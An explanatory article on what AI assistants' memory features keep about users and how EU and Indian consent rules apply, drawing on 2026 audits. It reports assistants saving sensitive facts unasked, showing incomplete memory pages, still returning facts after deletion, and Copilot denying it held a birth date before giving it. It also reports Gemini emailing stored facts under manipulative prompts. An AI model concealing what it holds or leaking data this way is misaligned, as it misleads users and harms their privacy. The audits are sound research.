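# How data-protection consent rules shape what AI assistants remember about users

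## What does an AI assistant keep about its users, and which legal terms apply?

An AI assistant is a chat program that runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to continue the text it receives. Widely used examples include ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Early versions carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT gained a feature called memory in April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which carries facts about the user into later chats. Claude and Gemini now have similar features. Separately, the companies keep records of conversations for their own purposes, such as catching abuse and improving their products.

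Data-protection law governs both practices. In the European Union, the main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. India's newer statute, the *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (DPDP Act), lets the government bring provisions into force on different dates, and the government has done so. Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, and the government issued the detailed Rules on 14 November 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. The main operational rules do not take full effect until 13 May 2027, according to Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*.

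For example, a user asks an assistant for a week's meal plan and mentions in passing that she is pregnant and that her brother is in debt. The assistant saves both facts and infers that money is tight.

### Five places where the information can sit

While she is typing, everything is in the current conversation. *Training is not the same as chatting* (Willison, 2024) describes a language model as a stateless function, which takes in text, returns a continuation, and carries nothing over to the next call. A chat feels continuous because the program sends the model the whole exchange so far with every new message. If she mentions her pregnancy in her second message and asks about cheese in her ninth, the answer can take account of the pregnancy only because the second message is still part of the input. The limit on how much text fits is called the context window and is measured in tokens,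 each about three quarters of an English word.

A saved memory is a short note about the user that the assistant keeps after the chat ends and reads in later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT saves some notes because the user asks for them and others because the system rates them as useful context. The notes are separate from the transcripts, so deleting the chat about meal plans may not delete a note that came out of it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude writes its notes during the chat and files them by topic. This is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans, but Claude does not store notes about health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns that on. With the default settings, Claude should therefore not save a memory of the pregnancy.

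Chat-history recall needs no separate note and takes two forms, search and a profile. On Claude's paid plans, a user can ask what she discussed last month, and the system searches her old chats and shows the search on screen. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has had a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that draws on many conversations to keep a current profile of the user. For example, it updates a planned trip to Singapore to a past one after the date passes. Willison (2025) called the result "a dossier on our previous interactions" and conceded that his earlier account of chats that always start afresh no longer held for people who had the feature. For the woman with the meal plan, such a profile might read "expecting a baby, cooking on a budget", although she never asked for a profile or mentioned being on a budget.

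Service logs are the provider's record of conversations and technical events, kept whether or not memory is on. They include transcripts and details such as the user's internet address, browser and time of access. Retention varies widely with the settings. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives 18 months as the default for saved chats. If the user turns off activity saving, Google still holds new chats for 72 hours to respond and to protect itself, its users and the public. Chats that human reviewers have read are kept for up to three years, detached from the account, even if the user deletes her activity. OpenAI may hold logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Even with ChatGPT's memory off, OpenAI still makes what it describes as limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations.

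The last place an assistant may keep user information is the model itself. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. A provider can train a later model on old conversations, which may leave traces of them in its weights. For personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Memory has a separate setting, so turning off one does not turn off the other.

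The weights differ from the other places where user information is kept, because nobody can look up the record of the pregnancy in them. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) stresses that information an application saves usually sits in storage the company can query. It argues that this information may look to a lawyer like an ordinary database of personal information, with the ordinary duties of access, correction and deletion. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) similarly classify memorisation of training data as a model-level risk, and user interaction and monitoring as risks of the surrounding system.

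All of this rests on the providers' own descriptions of their products, not on audits.

### How a remark becomes a memory

Companies publish little about how their memory features work. Researchers disclose more about theirs, and the system that Chen, Wang and colleagues built at Beihang University (*JustMem*, 2026) is a fair guide to the general method, though commercial products will differ in detail.

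First, a language model picks out facts, events and preferences from a conversation that may matter later. It writes each one as a short card that makes sense on its own, such as "The user is pregnant" or "The user's brother is in debt". Each card also includes information about time and a link to the original conversation. Commercial assistants can do the same thing during a chat. In the early version of ChatGPT's memory that Willison described, the model could call a mechanism that recorded a short note.

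The system then has to store the card so that it can find it again, and it does this with an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list had only two numbers, one could plot every card as a dot on a map, and cards about food would cluster together. Chen and colleagues use 1,536 numbers per card, but the principle is the same. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*, *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is near 1 when they point the same way. A search can therefore succeed without any shared words. For example, "Which fish should I avoid?" can lead to the card about pregnancy, although neither "fish" nor "avoid" occurs on it.

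When the user asks a new question, the system computes its embedding and retrieves the cards whose embeddings are closest. In *JustMem*, another model ranks these cards by relevance, and the system keeps the top ten. It then adds them, along with the question, to the prompt, which is the text sent to the model that writes the answer.

Providers have good engineering reasons to keep short notes about their users, however the law treats those notes. Notes cost less to process than the full text of every old conversation, and they can produce more accurate answers. Chen and colleagues compared the approaches on 500 questions about long chat histories, with a language model marking the answers. Supplying the full history took about 112,000 tokens per question and gave 77 per cent correct answers, while their card system took about 1,700 tokens and reached 83 per cent.

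The cards lose detail, however, so when a question depends on exact wording, the system in *JustMem* follows the link on the card and rereads the original conversation. The same fact is therefore stored at least twice, on a card and in a transcript, and removing one copy does not remove the other.

None of these steps alters the model. Willison quotes an Anthropic engineer, Jason Clinton, who explained that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same Claude model file, which never changes once loaded. The woman's pregnancy is recorded in a database and temporarily included in a prompt, so another user of the same model gets nothing from it. Loomba and Leong compare this to rereading notes and warn that the word "memory" obscures it for both users and companies. Her chats would alter the model only if the provider later trained on them, which is a separate decision with its own legal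 questions.

### The legal vocabulary

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, personal data means any information that relates to an identified or identifiable human being. France, Poland and Romania's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) restates the test for whether someone is identifiable, which considers every means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, directly or indirectly. A note in a registered user's account easily meets this test, even if it never gives her name. The EU is revising the GDPR through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, but this definition may well survive. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that the member states want to keep it, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

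The controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used, and most legal duties fall on it. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The same company can be either. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the controller for ChatGPT users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. But if a supermarket pays for access to OpenAI's models and builds its own meal planner on them, the supermarket would normally be the controller and OpenAI the processor. The content OpenAI processes for such business customers is covered by its contracts with them, not by its privacy policy.

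Indian law defines the same roles under different names. The statutory text in Commercial Law Publishers' *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* uses the term Data Fiduciary for whoever determines the purpose and means of processing. The Data Principal is the individual whom the data concerns, called the "data subject" in European law. If that individual is a child, the term also includes the child's parents.

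| European term | Indian term | In the meal-plan case |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Data Principal | The user, and also her brother |
| Controller | Data Fiduciary | The company that provides the assistant |
| Processor | Data Processor | A hosting firm that stores the notes on the company's instructions |
| Legal ground | Consent or "certain legitimate uses" | Whatever entitles the company to keep the note about the pregnancy |
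| Purpose limitation | Specified purpose | Planning meals, if that is what the company told her |

A controller needs a legal ground, a reason that the law accepts, for each use of personal data. The GDPR offers six, including consent, a contract with the user, a legal duty and the controller's legitimate interests. Legitimate interests allow a use without consent if the use is necessary and the person's own interests do not outweigh the controller's. India's DPDP Act allows only consent or "certain legitimate uses", which Mynd Solution's *Glossary of DPDP terms* traces to section 7. Unlike the GDPR's legitimate interests, these uses are a closed list of situations and involve no weighing of interests.

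Consent means a free, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement to a stated use of one's data. Providers disagree about how much of an assistant's memory depends on it. In Europe, Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory, while OpenAI lists contract and legitimate interests as its legal bases for personalisation, which includes memory.

Even with a legal ground, a controller may not freely reuse for one purpose what it collected for another. This rule is called purpose limitation. If a user discloses a pregnancy to get a safe menu, that alone does not allow the controller to use the information to sell prams. Under the DPDP Act, in the wording that ApniLaw reproduces, the "specified purpose" is the purpose mentioned in the notice that the Data Fiduciary gives to the Data Principal. Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more than the purpose requires, which is hard to reconcile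 with a system that saves information because it might prove useful later.

### What the assistant knows about the woman and her brother

The note that the user is pregnant is health data. The GDPR protects health data more strictly than other personal data, as one of its special categories, which also include data on subjects such as religion, politics and sexuality. The note is also the most useful of the saved items, since a meal plan that ignores a pregnancy could do harm.

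The note about the brother's debt is his personal data, because he is identifiable, at least to anyone who knows whose account this is. Debt is not a special category of data. He has probably never used the assistant and has had no chance to agree or object. This situation is common, since people often talk about their relatives. Google cites legitimate interests, not consent, as its legal basis for using personal data about others that users give Gemini to complete a request. Data minimisation also applies, and it is hard to see why a menu would require a note about the brother's debt.

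The conclusion that money is tight is an inference, and it may be false, since the debt is the brother's and his sister may be well off. It is still personal data about her. California's privacy statute expressly includes inferences that a business uses to profile a consumer, as Loomba and Leong note, and the GDPR's definition of personal data as "any information" about a person is broad enough to cover them. Loomba and Leong give an example of a wrong inference, in which a user with a gluten allergy asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend and the system concludes that the allergy has gone. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, but a user can hardly ask for the correction of an inference she doesn't know about.

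An item can belong to more than one of these classes. If the woman had never mentioned her pregnancy but had asked about folic acid and morning sickness, the assistant might have inferred it, and the note would have been both an inference and health data.

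## What do assistants store, show and delete in practice?

Two research teams published audits in 2026 that compared providers' descriptions of memory with how the products behaved. One team read the entries ChatGPT had saved about real people. The other gave five assistants facts about two invented people, then tried to retrieve those facts before and after deleting them.

### What ChatGPT saved about real users

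*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relied on people's right under the GDPR to a copy of their own data. The researchers recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that finds study participants, and analysed the records of 80 people who had obtained their data from OpenAI and donated it. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. Each saved memory leaves a line in the exported file, so the researchers could trace every entry to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 people. The conversations that produced them contained 22,971 prompts, or about one saved memory for every eleven prompts.

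To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the user's message for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". Only 84 entries, or 4 per cent, followed such a request. ChatGPT initiated the other 96 per cent. The search probably missed some requests, because the trigger words listed in the paper are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages.

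Zaman and Hoque (2026) covered that gap in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, a near-replication. They examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, searching for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowing for misspellings. ChatGPT had saved 95.36 per cent of the entries unasked. Both teams relied on trigger words, so both may have missed some requests, but they would have to have missed a great many to change the overall result. The finding is consistent with OpenAI's own statement that ChatGPT saves useful context unasked. An entry that nobody requested may still be lawful on a ground other than consent.

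The contents of the entries are harder to measure. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each entry using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28 per cent of entries as containing personal data and 7 per cent as containing special-category data. By these labels, 54 per cent of users had at least one special-category entry and 35 per cent had at least one about their health.

The 28 per cent figure is almost certainly too low as an estimate of the share of entries that are legally personal data. The labelling instructions included names, addresses and facts about someone's economic or social identity, but excluded "general facts" such as a language preference. The GDPR's definition is broader, and nearly everything in a registered user's memory meets it. The figure is better read as the share of entries with identifying details. Even for that purpose, the labels are not very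 reliable. On a sample of 100 entries, the model agreed with the human annotators only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent agreement among the humans.

The 7 per cent matters more, because OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details and other sensitive information unless the user explicitly asks. Seven per cent of 2,050 is about 140 entries, but the whole sample contained only 84 detected requests. Even if all of those requests had concerned health, religion or another sensitive subject, about 60 sensitive entries would have been saved without one, if the labels are right. Zaman and Hoque's data support the same conclusion, with 135 entries about conditions that carry a stigma, such as mental illness or drug use. They also report that 41 per cent of entries disclose health information, but most of those hold facts such as age or occupation, and their model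 gave 82 per cent of all entries the lowest possible risk score. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT tells users when it saves a memory, but when Zaman and Hoque tried this, the notice did not always appear.

Dash and colleagues also found psychological information in 52 per cent of the entries. They classified it using a scheme from research on how children come to understand other minds, which distinguishes desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs and a few other mental states. Desires were by far the most common, appearing in 73 per cent of the psychological entries, while emotions appeared in 14 per cent. An entry can count as psychological without ChatGPT having diagnosed the user. For example, a note that someone wants to improve his self-regulation counts, and he may well have said exactly that.

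A separate test tells us more about inferences. GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's earlier messages and memories, and rated 77 per cent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. In the meal-plan example, the conclusion that money is tight would fall into one of the last two groups. Some of the 9 per cent may have been supported by files that users had uploaded, which GPT-4o could not see. By a cruder measure, an average of 84 per cent of an entry's words appeared somewhere in the user's history.

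The researchers also built a tool that rewrites a prompt before the user sends it, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about ways of quitting. In a trial on 36 prompts, nearly all the rewritten versions revealed less about the user, and the answers stayed similar. The tool lets users choose what to reveal before they send a prompt, which ChatGPT's own controls mostly do not.

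### What five assistants kept about two invented people

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika on free accounts in June and July 2026. Because they used two personas rather than real users, they knew exactly what they had told each assistant. The personas had 83 attributes in 11 categories, ranging from name and blood type to bankruptcy, drug use and the death of a parent. They chose unusual values so that a correct answer was more likely to be remembered than guessed.

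For each persona, the researchers prepared about 13 conversations in which the facts came up during ordinary tasks, such as editing an email or planning expenses. The conversations included no requests to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chats but left the stored memory in place. To look for the facts, they read the memory page where there was one, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute by name. They counted an attribute as stored if it turned up at least once.

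The table gives shares of the 83 attributes. Replika's total and the column for targeted questions were calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Assistant | Stored unasked (all methods) | Shown on the memory page | Recovered by targeted questions | Gap between page and questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 71.1% | 31.3 |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | 48.2% | 9.6 |
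| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 34.9% | 34.9 |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 30.1% | 30.1 |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.0 |
| Mean | 48.9% | 20.7% | 41.9% | 21.2 |

ChatGPT kept 67 of the 83 attributes, including 91 per cent of those about health. Claude kept the fewest overall but kept every financial one, so an assistant that stores less can still store sensitive information.

The mean gap of 21.2 percentage points covers different situations. Gemini and Copilot displayed nothing after these conversations, so their gap is everything that the questions brought up. ChatGPT's page listed only 33 of the 67 attributes that the researchers recovered by any method. Claude's gap was zero because its page and the questions revealed the same number of facts, but the page was still incomplete. It listed 21 of the 26 attributes that all methods together found.

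Asking an assistant a general question is a poor substitute for a page listing everything it remembers. "What do you remember about me?" fell short of targeted questions by 19.0 points on average and drew only 5 attributes from Claude. To find the rest, a user would need to ask about each fact by name, which means already suspecting that the assistant holds it. Users are unlikely to ask an assistant to delete facts they don't know it has. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary is only "a high-level view" and may omit details, so the gap is documented for ChatGPT, but its size was not previously known.

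These storage figures are generous, however, because Jarin and colleagues repeated each experiment three times and counted an attribute if even one answer was correct. A lucky guess therefore counts as much as a fact that the assistant produces every time. ChatGPT surfaced 71.1 per cent of attributes at least once, but it gave the right value in only 35.0 per cent of its answers to targeted questions.

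Pasted text can make an assistant store more than its user intends. People often paste in an email or a document to have it summarised, and the assistant may take some of its wording for an instruction to save. In a second round of tests with such material, the stored share rose from 39.8 to 65.1 per cent for Copilot, from 31.3 to 47.0 for Claude, from 33.7 to 44.6 for Gemini and from 80.7 to 84.3 for ChatGPT, but fell by about 12 points for Replika. Claude kept no identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, after the ordinary conversations, but kept half of them in the second round. In the donated data, a search for trigger words will also count a pasted "remember" as the user's own request, so the true share of entries that users wanted may be lower than 4 per cent.

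Stored facts can also leave the assistant by email, and deleting the memory afterwards doesn't recall an email already sent. Of the five assistants tested, only Gemini would send emails on its own. Under manipulative prompts, it disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes to an outside recipient at least once. The overall disclosure rate was 31.9 per cent. Jarin and colleagues present this as a proof of concept for one product, and it shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often such disclosures happen to ordinary users.

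### What came back after deletion

To test deletion, the researchers removed the chats and stored memories through each product's settings, waited 48 hours and asked again. On average, ChatGPT still gave the correct fact in 17.8 per cent of its answers, Replika in 15.4, Copilot in 10.4, Gemini in 3.7 and Claude in 2.1.

These are shares of answers, so they can't be set against the 80.7 per cent of attributes that ChatGPT stored. They also average over ordinary and pasted material, and over plain and manipulative questions. A fairer comparison takes only the plain, targeted questions and looks at the share of correct answers while the stored memory was still there and after its deletion. (Replika's two "before" figures again follow from the means.)

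| Assistant | Ordinary chats: before | Ordinary chats: after | Pasted text: before | Pasted text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

After ordinary chats, deletion removed nearly everything the questions could recover from Gemini and Claude, but only about a quarter of what they could recover from ChatGPT. In Copilot, deletion made almost no difference after the ordinary chats but worked almost completely after the pasted text, although the product and controls were the same. A hidden copy that Copilot always keeps would not explain both results. A slow or failed deletion on one account might, since one account can greatly affect an average over only two personas.

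Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Attributes such as gender, marital status and drinking frequency have only a few likely values, so an assistant that is willing to answer will sometimes be right about a person it has never dealt with. Putting the same questions to a fresh account that never received the facts would test for this, but Jarin and colleagues report no such control. Guessing is a poor explanation for the more specific answers ChatGPT still gave after deletion, such as ulcerative colitis, an approved H-1B work visa and an estrangement from the persona's parents. However, the facts it mainly disclosed after the pasted text included relationship status, alcohol use and household details, which are much easier to guess.

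Using a model as judge is less of a worry here than in the study of donated data, because GPT-4.1 only had to compare each answer with a known value. It matched the human labels on 99 per cent of 500 test answers. With a 1 per cent error rate, though, Claude's result of 0.6 per cent, at the bottom of the table, can't be told apart from zero. Jarin and colleagues stress that all five assistants leaked something after deletion, but the evidence is strong for ChatGPT and weak for Claude and Gemini.

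Low figures can mislead too, because an assistant can stop repeating a fact without removing it from memory, as Ramesh (2026) points out in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* OpenAI offers this as a setting, "Don't mention this again", which reduces references to a fact but leaves its source in place. Refusals can also unintentionally hide stored facts. Under manipulative prompts, Gemini cited a privacy or safety policy in 27.5 per cent of cases and Replika in 2.5 per cent. In one test before full deletion, Copilot denied having the user's birth date when asked directly, then gave it in reply to a different prompt. Gemini's good score may therefore reflect either erasure or frequent refusals, and nobody can tell which from the chat alone. Google's option to delete all memories was also unavailable during the test, so the researchers could only delete Gemini's chat history.

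The timing of the test may explain ChatGPT's poor score. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems. When a user turns off chat-history recall, information derived from old chats may take up to 30 days to disappear, so a test on day 31 might have found less than one after 48 hours. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI also launched a new version of dreaming, its background memory process, and said it would reach free accounts over the following weeks, when Jarin and colleagues were testing free accounts. They describe clearing the chats and the list of saved memories, but OpenAI now lists the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps as other places to clear. Some of what they recovered may have been in a summary that the older controls did not reach, though this is a guess. Even if it is right, a user who followed the same steps could have wrongly believed the facts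 were gone.

Even controls that work can be too coarse for what a user wants. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a technical paper unrelated to Loomba and Leong's similarly titled article, notes that ChatGPT users can delete a whole conversation but not a single message. The woman with the meal plan could not delete the message about her pregnancy without also losing the rest of the chat, including its recipes.

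All these results describe products that keep changing. Meta AI and Perplexity both offered long-term memory in early 2026 but dropped it while Jarin and colleagues were doing their study, so the team had to leave them out. The donated ChatGPT data predate the June version of ChatGPT's memory. None of the five companies appears to have responded publicly to *FORGETMENOT*, and no other team appears to have repeated the study. Jarin and colleagues plan to release their software and personas, which would make it fairly easy to repeat. A repeat that included an account that never received the facts, and a second round of questions after 30 days, would resolve most of the doubt about ChatGPT's 17.8 per cent.

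## When does European law require consent for memory?

The GDPR contains no rule about AI memory, so whether a provider needs consent depends on what a note contains, where the provider stores it and how it uses it. A provider can probably keep notes about ordinary preferences without consent, as long as users know about it and can refuse. To keep health data or other special-category data, it will almost always need explicit consent. If the notes are stored on the user's own phone or laptop, the ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners, may require consent regardless of what they contain.

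Three of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR could realistically apply to memory: consent (Article 6(1)(a)), necessity for a contract with the user (6(1)(b)) and legitimate interests (6(1)(f)). The others cover legal duties, public tasks and threats to someone's life. The ground the provider relies on determines how the user can stop it from using her data. She can withdraw consent at any time. She can object to a use based on legitimate interests, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the provider relies on a contract, she has neither right, although the provider may still let her turn memory off.

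Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory. Consent is the most cautious legal basis, provided it is valid, but users who ignore the request get no memory. OpenAI relies on contract and legitimate interests, and it is less clear that these are enough.

### Is memory necessary for the contract?

A provider can't use the contract ground simply by writing memory into its terms of service. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 2/2019* on online services that the data use must be objectively necessary for something integral to the service the user signed up for. Personalised content can meet this test for some services, depending on how the provider promotes the service, what an average user expects and whether the service would work without personalisation. If personalisation mainly serves to keep people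 engaged, the provider needs another ground.

One example in the EDPB's guidelines resembles an assistant's memory. A hotel search engine builds a profile of what each user spent on past bookings and uses it to recommend hotels. The EDPB considers the profile unnecessary for the contract, because the user only asked for hotels that match their search.

The EU's Court of Justice set a strict test for contractual necessity in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21, July 2023). Germany's competition authority had ordered Facebook's owner to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites unless they consented. The Court held that using personal data is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to the contract's main purpose and no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. It accepted that personalised content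 was useful to Facebook's users, but thought the network could offer an equivalent service without it. It left the final finding to the German court.

General-purpose assistants look like a weak case on this test. ChatGPT worked before it had memory, and it still works for people who switch memory off.

OpenAI could reply that memory is a separate service. The Court said that if a contract combines services that can run independently, each must be assessed separately, and storing notes is plainly indispensable to a memory service. This argument is convincing for a user who deliberately turned memory on or typed "remember that I'm vegetarian", but less so for someone who opened a chatbot to plan meals and found memory already on. In Dash and colleagues' sample, ChatGPT saved nearly all its entries without a detected request. A companion chatbot such as Replika has a better argument, since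 a continuing relationship is much of what it sells.

Even where the contract ground applies, it covers only remembering information about the user. A provider that also studies the notes to improve its product needs another ground for that, because the EDPB does not generally regard service improvement as necessary to provide the service.

### The three steps of legitimate interests

Legitimate interests is the better legal basis for most notes. The EDPB explained how the three-step test for legitimate interests applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The opinion covers the development and deployment of AI models rather than assistants' memory, but the steps are the same for any use of personal data.

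The company must first name an interest that is lawful, precisely described and real, not speculative. This is rarely difficult. The EDPB gives the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users, and providing answers that take account of what the user has already said should qualify too.

The provider must then show that it needs the data and that a less intrusive method would not work as well. Remembering that a user is vegetarian saves her from repeating it every week. Keeping a blood type that came up while she was editing an email is much harder to justify. In Jarin and colleagues' tests with ordinary chats, Claude kept fewer than half as many facts as ChatGPT. The study did not measure whether this made Claude's memory less useful, but the comparison suggests that a provider can offer memory while keeping far less. A provider could also ask before saving, or search old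 chats only when the user refers to them.

The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the user's interests and rights. Users' reasonable expectations count heavily. In the *Meta* case, the Court thought that users of a free social network could not reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent. It also doubted that Meta's interest in improving its product could justify collecting data on such a scale. According to the EDPB, publishing a privacy notice is not enough to show that users could reasonably expect their data to be used in a given way.

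A user who says on Monday that she is vegetarian is unlikely to be surprised if the assistant knows it on Friday, but she may well be surprised by a profile that combines remarks from fifty conversations. Safeguards can help the company's case, such as the unconditional opt-out that the EDPB suggests offering before data is used for AI training. But an opt-out does little for users who cannot tell what they are opting out of. ChatGPT's memory page, for instance, showed only about half of what ChatGPT had stored. By these criteria, short notes that the user can see and that relate to her requests would probably pass, while a running profile that she can see only in part might not.

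### Health data and inferences

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits any use of special-category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Neither contract nor legitimate interests is among them. A provider that wants to remember an illness therefore needs both a ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

Most of the exceptions cover areas such as employment, medical care, research and legal claims. One covers data that people have "manifestly made public", but the Court held in *Meta* that the person must have clearly intended to make the data accessible to the general public. Data shared in a private chat with an assistant does not qualify. A consumer product must therefore rely on explicit consent, which means an express statement of agreement.

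A user who tells an assistant "Remember that I'm pregnant" may well be stating her consent, if she knows what the assistant will do with the note. If she only mentions her pregnancy while asking for recipes, she arguably wants the assistant to use the fact in its answer, but she has not stated her consent to its use in later conversations.

Article 9 also covers inferences. In a Lithuanian case (C-184/20, 2022), the Court held that Article 9 applied to publishing the name of an official's partner because the name could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else. The Court had already said in *Meta* that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for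 it.

Taken literally, this covers much of what people tell assistants. Someone who asks for halal recipes has probably revealed a religion, and someone who asks about folic acid may have revealed a pregnancy. Under *Meta*, if a company collects a set of data as a block and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

The design of the memory makes a legal difference here, because a system that writes separate notes can leave out sensitive details, while one that searches whole transcripts has access to all of them. Claude's default of leaving sensitive subjects out of its notes follows the distinction in Article 9 fairly closely. OpenAI aims for something similar with ChatGPT, but Dash and colleagues' data suggest that it saves some sensitive entries without being asked. Filtering out most sensitive entries doesn't give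 a company consent to store the rest.

### Notes on the user's own device

The notes discussed so far are stored on the provider's servers. OpenClaw, an AI agent that can send emails and manage calendars, writes its memories to the user's disk, and some new phones have a built-in agent that remembers instructions by default. Zhang and Zhu argue in *Memory as cookies* (2026) that notes on the user's device fall under the same rule as cookies, the small files that websites leave in a browser to recognise returning visitors.

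Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on electronic communications, requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or gains access to information already there. An exception applies if the storage or access is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested.

Zhang and Zhu find three conditions in the rule and think local memory easily meets them all. The notes are information, the phone or laptop is the user's "terminal equipment", and memory involves both storing information and reading it later, though the Directive's wording requires only one of the two. They add that memory serves much the same purposes as cookies, such as recognising a user and personalising what she gets. If they are right, legitimate interests can't replace consent for storing or reading the notes, and the rule covers a harmless note about mushrooms as well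 as one about a pregnancy.

An agent's memory is most like a cookie when the agent keeps its notes on the user's device but sends them to a remote model as part of the prompt, as a browser sends a cookie back to a website. If the model also runs locally and no data leaves the device, it is harder to say that an outsider has gained access to anything, though the company's software has still stored something there.

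Whether consent is required then depends largely on the exception. A person who installs an agent because it remembers her instructions has arguably requested that memory, and the agent can't provide it without storing them. A manufacturer that turns memory on by default in a phone that people buy for other reasons has a weaker claim to the exception.

Zhang and Zhu have doubts about the consequences of their own reading. They cite research by Santos and colleagues, who counted 22 legal requirements for a valid cookie banner, most of which nobody can properly check. They also worry about adding another layer to a framework that already includes the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. Their most serious objection is that companies could avoid the cookie rule by moving memory to the cloud, which would leave users with less privacy. Only notes on a user's own phone trigger the rule, though they may be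 less intrusive than notes on a company's server. This objection is a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that their reading of the present law is wrong.

### The Italian cases and the Council of Europe's draft

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has fined several chatbot companies, mostly for failings more basic than choosing the wrong legal ground for memory. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop using Italian users' data, and in April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal ground for its uses of data by the time of the 2023 order, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way to check users' ages.

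The OpenAI case began with press reports of a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The Garante fined the company €15 million. Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an appropriate legal ground.

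The Court of Rome suspended that decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court's full reasoning, which became available in May, shows that it annulled the decision on jurisdictional grounds. Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

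Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one country answers mainly to that country's authority. OpenAI set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the Italian investigation, so the Irish authority would normally lead any case about ChatGPT's memory today. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, had no such office. Italy's authority, the Garante, fined its American operator €158,000 in July 2026 for informing users poorly, completing an impact assessment late and other failings, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported.

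In both the Replika and OpenAI decisions, the Garante objected that the company had not chosen a legal basis before it started processing personal data. The decisions show that providers need to choose a basis in advance, but not whether contract or legitimate interests would be sufficient for memory.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, discusses memory more directly in its guidelines on language-model systems, which were still a draft in May 2026. The guidelines interpret the Council's data-protection treaty, Convention 108+, and add no new rules to the GDPR. They list inadequate consent mechanisms as a risk, "especially for secondary uses of data", and include personalisation among those uses. If that is right, the contract ground looks even weaker, because a secondary use is hardly indispensable to the main service.

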